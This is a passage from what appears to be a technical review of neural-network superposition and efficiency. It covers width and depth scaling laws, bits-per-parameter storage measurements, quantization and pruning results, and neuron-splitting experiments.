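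In the strong regime, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for different frequency distributions, where m is the width. In the larger models, the fitted exponent was 1.01 when frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 when they fell linearly. The loss falls this way because interference adds a squared error proportional to the squared overlap between directions, which averages about 1/m. Random directions have the same average, so an exponent near 1 is only weak evidence of how well training arranged the directions.

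The exponent changed only when feature frequencies were very uneven. Above an α of about 1.5, it rose towards 2(α−1). Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happens because about m²/2 frequent features get good directions and the remaining, rarer features cause most of the loss.

In the toy models under strong superposition, the feature vectors split into two groups, one with lengths slightly above 1 and the other slightly below. The longer vectors represented the more frequent features and numbered about m²/2, close to the maximum size of an equiangular tight frame. Their squared overlaps with each other averaged 1/m, as for random directions, but usually varied much less from pair to pair. When features were about equally common, the variation was close to zero, as in an ideal frame. Training therefore improved on random directions by spreading the overlap more evenly, which is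 where packing theory leaves the most room for improvement.

When feature frequencies were very uneven, the overlaps varied more than those of random directions. Giving common features more room also makes overlaps unequal, so this variation doesn't necessarily mean the packing is bad.

### Overlaps and loss in four model families

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature. A model's output matrix holds one vector per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the last layer's vector. The vocabularies have around 50,000 tokens or more, while the models' widths are at most several thousand. Every token's vector had a length clearly above zero, so the models represented all the tokens and were in strong superposition by this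 definition.

The mean squared overlap between token directions was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width, though the data were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line. This measurement can't distinguish good arrangements from mediocre ones, because even the best arrangement scores close to a random one. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at its smallest width, 768, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is only 1.5% below the average for random directions. The variation in overlap between pairs would be more informative, but Liu and colleagues compared it with random directions only in the toy models.

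To link these overlaps to the loss, suppose the last layer's vector points exactly along the correct token's direction. Each wrong token's score then depends on the overlap between its direction and the correct token's. If the overlaps are small, one can expand the cross-entropy loss in powers of them. The main term that depends on width is then proportional to the squared overlaps, and so to 1/m.

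This works only if the directions don't get longer as models get wider. With long enough directions, the correct token would receive almost all the probability and the loss would nearly vanish, however much the directions overlapped. Liu and colleagues reason that this doesn't happen because most sentences can continue in several ways, so a model has to spread its probability over them. In all four model families, the average length changed little with model size.

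Finally, they measured every model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

loss = C / m^a + constant

The fit used the same exponent a and coefficient C for all models, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of family and text collection. It gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. A second estimate comes from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on model size and data. Their loss falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows with width as m^2.52. Multiplying the two exponents gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

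### What a lower coefficient would be worth

The exponent determines how quickly loss falls as width increases, and the coefficient determines how high the loss is at any given width. Liu and colleagues conclude that the exponent can't be improved for natural language, although it might be for specialised tasks with very uneven feature frequencies. They are more hopeful about the coefficient and suggest that designs such as nGPT may already lower it by encouraging superposition.

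Even a modest reduction in C would be valuable. If C fell by 10%, a model without that reduction would need to be wider by a factor of (1/0.9)^(1/0.91), or 1.12, to reach the same loss. The parameter count grows as m^2.52, so that model would need about a third more parameters.

| Reduction in C | Equivalent increase in width | Equivalent increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
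| 5% | 5.8% | 15% |
| 10% | 12% | 34% |
| 20% | 28% | 86% |

A network could therefore be within 10% of the best coefficient, which many people would call near-optimal, and still waste a quarter of its parameters.

Rearranging the token directions is unlikely to achieve that much by itself. If the loss followed the mean squared overlap, moving GPT-2's tokens from random directions to the best possible frame would lower C by 1.5% at width 768, and by 8% for the same vocabulary at width 4,096. These reductions are equivalent to increasing the parameter count by about 4% and 27%, and training may already have captured part of them. Larger gains would have to come from other changes, such as giving common tokens more room or changing the training loss or the architecture.

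### What a matching exponent can't prove

The language-model results depend on treating tokens as features. The weak regime would need an α of about 1.9 to produce an exponent of 0.91. Measured token frequencies have an α close to 1, which rules out that explanation. But the frequencies of a model's real features are unknown. If they were much more uneven than token frequencies, dropped features could produce the same exponent.

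If the features are tokens, the power law should end when the width reaches the vocabulary size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that language may contain more independent things than the vocabulary has tokens, in which case the power law would continue beyond that width.

Tokens also differ from internal features in that only one token is correct at each position, while an internal layer may have to represent hundreds of active features at once. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, the toy model's loss followed 1/m only when its width m exceeded a critical value of roughly k ln(d/k), where d is the number of features and k is the number active at once. For a million features with 100 active, the critical width is about 900, less than the width of most language models. With 1,000 active, it is about 6,900, which exceeds the width of all but the largest models in the study. In that case,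 the loss of narrower models would hardly depend on width. Uneven feature frequencies raise the critical width further.

Shi and colleagues object that the measurements cover only the output matrix and are not direct evidence about the layers in between. Those layers have no ready-made list of feature directions, so measuring overlaps there would first require recovering the features, which would introduce errors.

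Several theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m without superposition. For example, if many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, averaging them makes the squared error inversely proportional to the number of parts. Liu and colleagues consider this less relevant to language models because it assumes the network has more capacity than it needs. Shi and colleagues suggest the stricter test of checking whether interference predicts how the loss changes when someone alters the width or the feature statistics. The four model families can't provide this test, partly because their wider models also have more layers.

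### Separating width from depth

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models with separate terms for width, number of layers and training data. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08, which supports the 1/m law better than the original fit does. The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss due to depth.

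Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues also examined how each layer changes the model's internal vector. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers each turned the vector by a similar small angle for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models these turns were smaller, and successive changes had little relation to one another. They conclude that most layers make similar corrections whose errors partly average out, instead of building on one another's results.

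They call this use of depth inefficient but robust. In toy networks whose layers approximated a smooth process, the error fell as the inverse cube of the depth after enough training. If they are right, the architecture gap may be large even in a model that packs its features perfectly.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined the results into one formula:

loss = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_D/D^(1/3) + constant

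Here ℓ is the number of layers and D is the number of training tokens. They argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents, so near-term improvements have to come from the coefficients. They attribute only the width term to superposition.

The number of parameters grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to depth, so the formula gives the lowest loss for a given parameter budget when the width term is twice the depth term. If training compute is also divided optimally between model size and data, the data term equals the other two combined. Data then accounts for half of the reducible loss (the part above the constant), width for a third and depth for a sixth.

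Under the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to c_m² × c_ℓ × c_D³. If better packing lowered the width coefficient c_m by 10%, it would therefore save 19% of the compute. The same reduction would save 10% for the depth coefficient c_ℓ and 27% for the data coefficient c_D. Lowering c_m by 10% is also equivalent to having about 23% more parameters. This is less than the one-third increase calculated earlier because C combined the effects of width and depth, and only the width term shrinks here.

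These estimates depend on the formula being right. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents before fitting the coefficients, though they report that fits with free exponents also work well. For Pythia, the width and depth terms were estimated from only six models. The differences in coefficients between model families were modest compared with the large uncertainties, so we can't yet tell from the data which design choices lower c_m. Liu and Gore's clearest example of a better coefficient is Muon, a training algorithm that gives a constant-factor speedup with about the same exponent, but they don't attribute that gain to superposition.

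### Choosing the shape of a model

Explicit knowledge of superposition might improve the choice of width. Liu and Gore calculate from the Chinchilla fit that a model's width should be about 64 times its number of layers. Ratios between about 20 and 180 raise the reducible loss by less than 5%, and existing model families cluster near the predicted optimum. Practitioners seem to have found good shapes by trial and error. Still, a 5% difference isn't trivial, because making up for it takes about a third more compute by Liu and Gore's formula.

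In a study of much smaller models, the best depth grew faster with size than Liu and Gore's formula implies. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained 254 models in 152 shapes, with between 0.3 million and 50 million parameters. The best depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.46, compared with 1/3 in the formula. For a model with 100 times as many parameters, that means 8.3 times as many layers instead of 4.6 times. The formula is meant for large models, so it may not apply to models this small.

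Sun and colleagues connect a model's shape to what they call gradient superposition. They measured how strongly a trained model's outputs respond to small changes in the input, and how much the responses to different parts of the input overlap. They combined the two measurements into one number. Within each budget of 10 million parameters or more, this number had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the loss, so shapes with a lower number tended to have a lower loss. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative.

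The number doesn't count features, and a low value can have causes other than good packing. For example, a network that ignored its input would score zero. In one of Sun and colleagues' toy experiments, the network with the most training data had a slightly higher loss than a constant guess. The correlation also doesn't show that reducing the overlap would improve a model.

### Superposition and training speed

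Superposition might also affect how quickly a network learns. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed factor. Without superposition, the network learned the features in order from the most common to the rarest. The loss fell as a power of training time, and the exponent depended on the feature frequencies and the factors. In one case the exponent was 0.09, so training ten times as long lowered the loss by only 19%.

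They then made the network work in a narrower space where the features overlapped. The exponent rose to about 1 for every combination of frequencies and factors they tested, so training ten times as long cut the loss by about 90%, until the limited width kept it from falling further. Overlap mixes the features, which lets the network learn common and rare ones in parallel.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of superposition, because the overlapping network also had a ReLU and a bias that the other network lacked. Chen, Chen and colleagues say that the exponent of 1 appears only with these additions. The feature directions were random and fixed during training, so the speedup didn't depend on arranging them well.

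The result doesn't match language models well either. Liu and Gore put the exponent for training time at about 1/3 and attribute it to softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, rather than to superposition. Fits to the Chinchilla data gave similar exponents for dataset size, 0.28 and 0.37.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure how many features each neuron carries. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activity and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

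F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If 1,000 features have equal shares of the total activation, F is 1,000. If ten of them account for 90% of it and the other 990 share the rest equally, F is about 22. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the effective features per neuron, and a value above 1 indicates superposition.

In a test on 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into five neurons, the values obtained through the autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the models' weights. In an early feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 features were active on some inputs. The paper's main text gives the effective number as 5,600, which would be about 11 per neuron, while a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 per neuron.

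Either figure would mean substantial superposition, but the absolute numbers are unreliable. Bereska and colleagues found that the count depends on the size of the autoencoder. In a small test network, when the penalty for using many features was strong enough, the count levelled off as the autoencoder grew. When the penalty was weak, the count kept rising because the autoencoder split single features into finer pieces. They recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way.

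The measure also ignores which features are active together, although this determines how much they interfere. A count of 11 or 20 features per neuron doesn't show whether the same layer could have represented 40 just as accurately.

Using this method, Bereska and colleagues did find a setting where networks avoided superposition. As they reduced the number of dimensions in small transformers that reverse or sort sequences, the number of effective features per dimension rose to about 1 and stopped there. Performance collapsed when they reduced the dimensions further. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so overlap would cause constant interference. Limited width alone therefore doesn't make networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

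### Distance from an information-theoretic limit

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) compares trained language models with a limit from information theory. The limit comes from the information bottleneck, a theory of how to compress an input while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. For a language model, the input is the preceding text and the target is the text that follows, so an ideal representation would keep only the information about the preceding text that helps predict what comes next.

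Researchers estimated how much information the model's internal vectors carry about its input and about the text that follows, then divided the second amount by the first. The upper limit of this ratio is 1, which would mean that everything the model keeps from its input is informative about what follows. During training, OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, first gained information about the following text and then slowly discarded information about its input, which moved it towards the limit. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter version drifted slowly away from the limit late in training, so gradient descent doesn't automatically reach the limit.

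Finished models from several families clustered near the limit. Across 47 models, those with a higher ratio tended to do better on benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.52. The amount of information about which answers people prefer was a better predictor of performance, with a correlation of 0.76.

The limit is simplified. Conklin and colleagues note that the true limit can be stricter, because an ideal representation may have to carry some information about the input that doesn't help prediction. A model with a ratio below 1 could therefore already be as good as possible. The estimates also use at most four tokens of context, although the models read up to 512. With longer contexts, most sequences appear only once in the sample, which can push the ratio towards 1 regardless of how the model represents them.

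More importantly for the question of headroom, the information bottleneck concerns which information a model keeps, not how many dimensions it uses to store it. A model of width 1,000 and one of width 10,000 could carry the same information and have the same ratio.

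## Measurements of storage: bits per parameter and what compression removes

The best possible loss on ordinary text is unknown, so storage experiments train networks on invented data whose information content is known exactly. In most of these tests, well-trained transformers store between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, whatever their architecture. Networks seem to have little room to use their parameters more efficiently, but more room to use the bits within each parameter more efficiently, because trained models still work after losing much of their weights' precision.

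### Counting the bits a network has learned

Suppose a dataset gives each invented person a random birth date, with 12 possible months, 28 days and 200 years. That makes 67,200 possible dates, so each date carries log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. If a trained model assigns the correct date a probability of 1/4, its loss on that date is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so it has stored about 14 bits about the date.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this idea to whole biographies. Each invented person has a name and six random attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. With losses measured in bits, their formula is

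bits per parameter = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − attribute loss)] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible attribute combinations, and P the number of parameters. The attributes of one person carry log₂ S₀ = 47.6 bits.

For example, a model with 2.5 million parameters might train on data about 100,000 people. If there are 160,000,000 possible names, its loss on each name before training is at least log₂ 160,000,000 = 27.3 bits. Once it has memorized all 100,000 names but cannot predict which one comes next, that loss is log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, so it has learned about 10.6 bits per name. If its loss on the attributes has fallen from 47.6 bits to 9, it has learned another 38.6 bits per person. The total is 49.2 bits per person, or 4.92 million bits for all 100,000 people, which is 1.97 bits per parameter.

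The other common method uses strings of random tokens, which have no grammar or facts to learn. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) built each string from 64 tokens drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so each string carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a model's total loss on a string is 200 bits, it has stored 704 − 200 = 504 bits about that string. As a check, they measured the same models on strings not in the training data and found less than 0.25 stored bits per string.

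Both methods require a dataset that contains more information than the network can hold. Otherwise they measure the size of the dataset instead of the network's capacity.

### Between two and four bits

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. After 1,000 exposures, depth and width made little difference, and neither did switching to the LLaMA or Mistral architecture or removing every feed-forward layer. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored 1.3 times less per parameter, although it used 8.8% of its parameters on any one input.

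Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, used random strings to estimate that language models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83.

These numbers come from different tasks, so they need not agree on a single constant. A model that learns biographies must also learn the sentences around the facts, which doesn't count towards its score. Simpler tasks can also give lower figures. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that memorised random labels stored only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. The networks that Adler and colleagues trained on logical formulas began to fail at about a third of a bit per parameter.

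### Better tuning can save width without saving parameters

Earlier experiments might have understated capacity because of poor training settings. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, tested this with random facts written as triples, such as "Paris, capital of, France". They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a whole dataset, allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact, and tuned the training settings automatically.

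When only the learning rate and batch size were tuned, the width a network needed to memorise N facts grew roughly as N^0.75. Tuning weight decay and the learning-rate schedule as well reduced this growth to logarithmic in N, and a network of width 19 memorised 49,920 facts. The architecture and loss function were the same, so ordinary training had missed much better solutions that gradient descent could reach with other settings. This is a clear exception to the premise that gradient descent finds a near-optimal packing by default, although finding the better solutions didn't require a theory of superposition.

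Basareh and colleagues conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width. But the parameter count did not shrink in the same way, because each of the 16,640 entities had its own vector in the embedding table. In the largest network, this table held about 316,000 of the 321,000 parameters. The facts carried about 14 bits each, or 700,000 in total, which is 2.2 bits per parameter. For the six largest datasets, bits per parameter levelled off between 2.04 and 2.19, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result, even with up to 40 times as many exposures.

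Another of their experiments shows the same trade-off. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which made the embedding table much smaller, and the required width rose from 6 to 45. If the objects were again random, the first network stored about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8. Most of the second network's parameters were outside the embedding table, so the limit of about 2 bits is not specific to embeddings.

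### Adapters and looped models

Tan and colleagues measured how much information LoRA adapters store. These are small sets of weights trained on top of a frozen model, and they add a low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, while training the whole model gave 3.95. Stopping after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 lowered the measurements by 14% to 34%, and the longest runs were still improving slowly.

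Adapters of about the same size stored different amounts depending on which layers they were in. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, those in feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and those in attention layers stored 2.03. So gradient descent may use a given set of weights well even when training a different set of the same size would store about 50% more.

A frozen network can also limit how much an adapter stores for reasons unrelated to packing. On a randomly initialised model, an adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter because the model's output scores were too small to make any token likely. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter.

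Looped models apply the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that looped and ordinary models both store about 2 bits per parameter. Yet their looped models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Based on controlled experiments, they attribute the gain to better use of stored facts, such as combining two facts to answer a question. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites separate work in which looping helped more with reasoning than with memorisation.

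A network can therefore be at its storage limit and still have a large architecture gap. Zhu and colleagues' models got similar benchmark results with about a third as many parameters, although each loop required additional arithmetic.

| Network | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 100 exposures | biographies | about 1 |
| GPT-2-style, 1,000 exposures | biographies | 2.0–2.3 |
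| One layer, up to 40,000 exposures | random triples | 2.04–2.19 |
| Looped and ordinary models | synthetic facts | about 2 |
| GPT-style, 16-bit weights | random strings | 3.51 |
| GPT-style, 32-bit weights | random strings | 3.83 |
| LoRA adapters | random strings | 2.0–3.4 |
| Small transformers | random labels | 0.78–0.83 |

### Why 3.6 bits out of 16 is not a measure of waste

The number of values a weight can take is a poor guide to how much a network can store and retrieve, as the simplest kind of memory shows. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, but storing only 3.6 bits per weight does not necessarily mean that more than three quarters of each weight is wasted.

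A linear associative memory is a single d × d table of weights, W. It receives a vector that stands for a question and multiplies it by W. It then compares the result with n possible answer vectors by taking dot products, and the answer with the highest score wins. Suppose all the question and answer vectors are random. If the correct answer's score is about 1, interference from the other stored pairs gives each wrong answer a random score with a standard deviation of about √n/d. The largest of these wrong scores is near √(2n ln n)/d. The correct answer wins only if this is below 1, so the memory needs

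d² ≥ 2n ln n

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved that this estimate is exact in the limit of large memories. A table W that retrieves every pair exists when d² is above the threshold of 2n ln n, but not when it is below. Each pair carries log₂ n bits because it picks one of n answers. The total at the threshold is therefore n log₂ n = d²/(2 ln 2) bits, or 0.72 bits per weight. With d = 1,000, the million weights can store about 46,500 pairs.

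Each weight in this theorem is a real number with unlimited precision, yet it stores less than one bit. The limit comes from interference and from the memory's simple retrieval method. Similarly, a classical result from 1965 shows that a single threshold neuron with unlimited precision can reproduce at most about two random yes-or-no labels per weight.

The linear memory is also one of the few networks where training can be compared with a known optimum. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) reports training such memories with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. The trained memories stored slightly more than the formula allows, which is possible because the formula is exact only for very large memories. The Hebbian rule, which adds up the products of each question vector and its answer vector, stores only a quarter as many bits. Training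 also came close to the predicted limit when Giorlandino and colleagues forced the table through a narrower middle layer, a harder problem in which gradient descent could in principle get stuck. These results directly support the premise that training packs information well for simple storage.

Transformers can exceed 0.72 bits per weight because they also train the question and answer vectors and can compute nonlinear functions. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can memorise N facts with only about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. N random yes-or-no facts contain N bits, so each parameter would have to store about √N bits. For a million facts, this is roughly 1,000 bits per parameter, far more than any practical number format provides.

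Training also needs more precise weights than the finished network does. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so rounding would discard an update of 0.0001 to a weight of 1. Many such updates can add up to a useful change, which is why developers often keep a more precise copy of the weights during training.

A language model's weights store information and also perform computation. The biography test doesn't count knowledge of grammar, and random strings contain no grammar, so neither test measures how much precision the computation requires. Reducing the precision of a trained model's weights tests more directly how much the model needs.

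### How far finished models can shrink

Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained models' weights from 16 bits to 8 and found almost no loss of stored knowledge, even in models filled to capacity. At least half the bits in each weight were therefore unnecessary once training had finished. Rounding to 4 bits cut stored knowledge from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

Released language models often tolerate more compression than these full test models. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked 27 quantized models with 0.35 billion to 14 billion parameters to define 429 rare words and use them in sentences. A popular 4-bit format caused no detectable damage in any model with at least 1 billion parameters. At about 2.6 bits per weight, most models above 3 billion parameters kept most of their definitions. However, every model below 2 billion lost 20% to 67% of its definitions,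 and some models became unusable.

The smaller models often still used words that they could no longer define. One model's output described "dirge" as probably a misspelling of "dire", then included a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe". Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reliably reveal such losses. It rose by 44.7% in a model that lost 3.6% of its definitions and by 47.6% in one that lost 43.6%.

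Pruning lowers accuracy more than quantization does at a similar compressed size. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of six models with 0.5 billion to 3.8 billion parameters, in which quantizing to 4 bits reduced accuracy by at most 5.6%, while deleting 75% of the weights reduced it by up to 48%. Both methods shrink a 16-bit model to about a quarter of its size, though the pruned model also needs almost one extra bit per original weight to record which weights remain. These results are consistent with most weights being in use but few needing 16 bits, as one would expect if many features share the same weights. But other explanations are possible, and the comparison didn't measure superposition.

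Some of the difficulty of compressing well-trained models comes from the learning-rate schedule, which developers can change, rather than from extra information stored in the weights during longer training. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports a finding by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues (2026) that quantization error rises sharply once the learning rate starts to fall, even while the model keeps improving on unseen text. Other researchers cited in the paper made models more robust to 4-bit quantization by shortening this final phase or using a higher peak learning rate.

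### Training directly at low precision

Developers can round a model's weights to low precision after training, or train with low-precision weights from the start so that the model adapts to the rounding. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the two approaches on the biography test, using models with about 27 million parameters and more facts than the models could store. The table gives the stored bits per parameter. In the "short cooldown" schedule, the learning rate stayed at its peak for 90% of training and fell only at the end, while the standard schedule lowered it gradually.

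| Weights | Rounded after training | Trained at this precision, standard schedule | Trained at this precision, short cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8-bit | 1.67–1.71 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4-bit | 0.12–0.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3-bit | 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary (three values) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

With a short cooldown, the 4-bit model stored 0.31 bits of knowledge per bit of weight memory, compared with 0.11 for the 16-bit model. Ignoring a small overhead for scaling factors, training at 4 bits nearly tripled the knowledge stored in a given amount of memory. Rounding a finished model to 8 bits is enough to double that amount. However, the 4-bit model stored 29% less per parameter, so it would need about 1.4 times as many parameters to hold the same facts.

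The low ternary score was partly a training failure. Under the standard schedule, ternary models learned many facts, then lost most of them while the learning rate passed through a certain range. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the failure to the output weights for birth months, which the models never learned to predict. These weights kept growing until the models' month predictions became extremely wrong. Removing the month from the biographies or making it predictable from the first name prevented the failure.

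In models labelled 50 million parameters, the short cooldown raised ternary storage from 6% of the 16-bit figure to 25%. The size of the gain depends on the measure. At the 25-million size, the main measure rose by a factor of 2.7, but one based on compression rose by a factor of only 1.2. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also leave open how much knowledge the collapsed models had actually lost, since the models' other predictions hardly changed.

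Rounding to 2.6 bits harms released models less than rounding to 4 bits harms these small models, probably because the experiment filled the small models to capacity. A model with spare capacity can store the same fact more robustly. The comparison can't establish that explanation, because the models also differ in size and were tested differently.

### Using feature geometry to choose what to remove

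If explicit knowledge of feature geometry improves compression, a method that uses feature directions or overlaps should preserve more of a network's ability than an ordinary method at the same compressed size. Few such methods seem to exist. Most research connecting features with compression instead uses sparse autoencoders to measure the damage after an ordinary method has compressed the network.

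This research does show that pruning preserves features better when it takes account of a layer's activity. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest weights. Wanda, a newer method, multiplies each weight's size by the typical strength of its input and deletes the weights with the smallest products. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares the two on three small language models, removing up to 60% of the weights. Wanda preserved the structure of the features up to 3.7 times better. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar advantage for Wanda and for SparseGPT, which also uses correlations between inputs.

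Neither method identifies any features, but both already use some information about their geometry. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a table W, and a compressed table W′ replaces it. The average squared error in the layer's output is

average of |(W − W′)h|² = trace of (W − W′) C (W − W′)ᵀ

where C is the average of hhᵀ, a table of how strongly each pair of inputs is active together. If h is a sum of independent features with mean zero, then

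C = σ₁² w₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂² w₂w₂ᵀ + … + σ_d² w_dw_dᵀ

where σᵢ² is the average squared value of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. The error depends on the features only through C, which a developer can measure without finding a single feature. SparseGPT and the quantization method GPTQ use the whole of C, while Wanda uses only its diagonal. For this measure of error, a complete list of feature directions would add nothing.

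Explicit features could still help close the objective gap by changing the aim of compression. A developer might want to protect a feature that is rarely active but important for safety or a valuable task, and C would give it little weight. But the developer would need to know which features matter, and Borobia and colleagues found that how well a feature's geometry survived pruning did not predict its causal importance. Protecting the best-preserved features could therefore waste space on ones that hardly affect the output.

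It isn't clear which kinds of features need protection during compression. In Borobia and colleagues' experiments, pruning mainly destroyed common, generic features and preserved rare ones. By contrast, Singh and colleagues found that quantizing small models did the most damage to definitions of rare words. They also cite a study of larger models in which compression hurt performance more on questions about popular subjects than on those about obscure ones.

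Features may be more useful for checking a compressed model than for choosing what to remove. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) found that perplexity can improve while features recovered by a sparse autoencoder degrade. A developer who checked the features might therefore reject a compressed model whose perplexity looked acceptable. So far, this gives the reply some support for diagnosing damage but little for making models smaller.

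### Has knowledge per parameter risen?

If developers had found much better ways to store facts, newer models should hold more of them than older models of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this prediction with 1,400 questions about facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of an obscure museum. The questions range from well-known facts to ones that even the largest models usually miss.

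Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation in scores. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than the number active on each input, as one would expect if facts take up space in all the experts.

Li then asked whether scores had risen over time at a fixed size. Among 100 models with known release dates, the estimated increase was about 0.13 percentage points per month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is also far below the 1.29 points per month that Li calculated would occur if knowledge per parameter doubled every 3.5 months, the rate other researchers had estimated for general ability.

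The interval rules out a rise as fast as that of general ability, but it still allows slower, meaningful progress. Because scores rise with the logarithm of size, the monthly increase can be converted into a doubling time for knowledge per parameter. This is roughly 35 months at the central estimate and 14 months at the upper end of the interval, which would mean an improvement of 1.6 or 3.4 times over two years.

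We would expect a flat trend if models had long been near their storage limit. It could also arise if newer models were no better at learning rare facts from their training data, however much spare capacity they had. Allen-Zhu and Li showed how large this second effect can be. They mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts "junk" text and trained the model on each useful fact 100 times. The model stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. When they put a special marker in front of every useful biography, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 with no added parameters.

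## Experiments that change width and sparsity

If knowing how features share neurons can make networks more efficient, redesigning a network using that knowledge should measurably improve it. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) spread the same number of weights over more neurons so that fewer features had to share each one. Accuracy rose a lot in networks with very few neurons and hardly at all in wider ones. For images, splitting the neurons at random usually worked as well as splitting them according to estimated features.

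### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Most of the networks had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Kong and colleagues first trained an ordinary dense network, in which every neuron connects to every input. They then changed it in four steps:

1. Replace each neuron with α copies, where α is usually 2 or 4. Each copy keeps the original bias and outgoing weights.
2. Divide the inputs among the copies, so that each incoming weight survives in only one of them. With α = 2, a neuron with 32 inputs becomes two neurons with 16 inputs each.
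3. Delete the smallest weights until the number of nonzero weights is the same as before. This offsets the extra outgoing weights from the first step.
4. Continue training, with the deleted connections fixed at zero.

The dense network received the same amount of extra training for comparison. Gradient descent never adds neurons, so the experiment measures part of the architecture gap while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed.

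The first task used logical formulas like those of Adler and colleagues, which are true if every input in at least one clause is on. Here each clause has four inputs, and no two clauses share an input. The clauses are the features, so the researchers knew which inputs belonged together. They could divide a neuron's inputs among its copies at random or keep each clause's inputs in the same copy.

### Why collisions should fall

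Kong and colleagues count a collision whenever one neuron receives all the inputs of two clauses, because training then pulls its weights towards two different targets. In a dense network, every neuron receives every input, so each neuron has a collision for every pair of clauses. Eight clauses form 28 pairs, so a dense network with eight neurons has 8 × 28 = 224 collisions.

After a random split, a neuron keeps each input with a probability of 1/α. Two clauses with s inputs each have 2s inputs in total, and the neuron keeps all of them with a probability of about α^(−2s). The network has α times as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of

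α × α^(−2s) = α^(−(2s−1))

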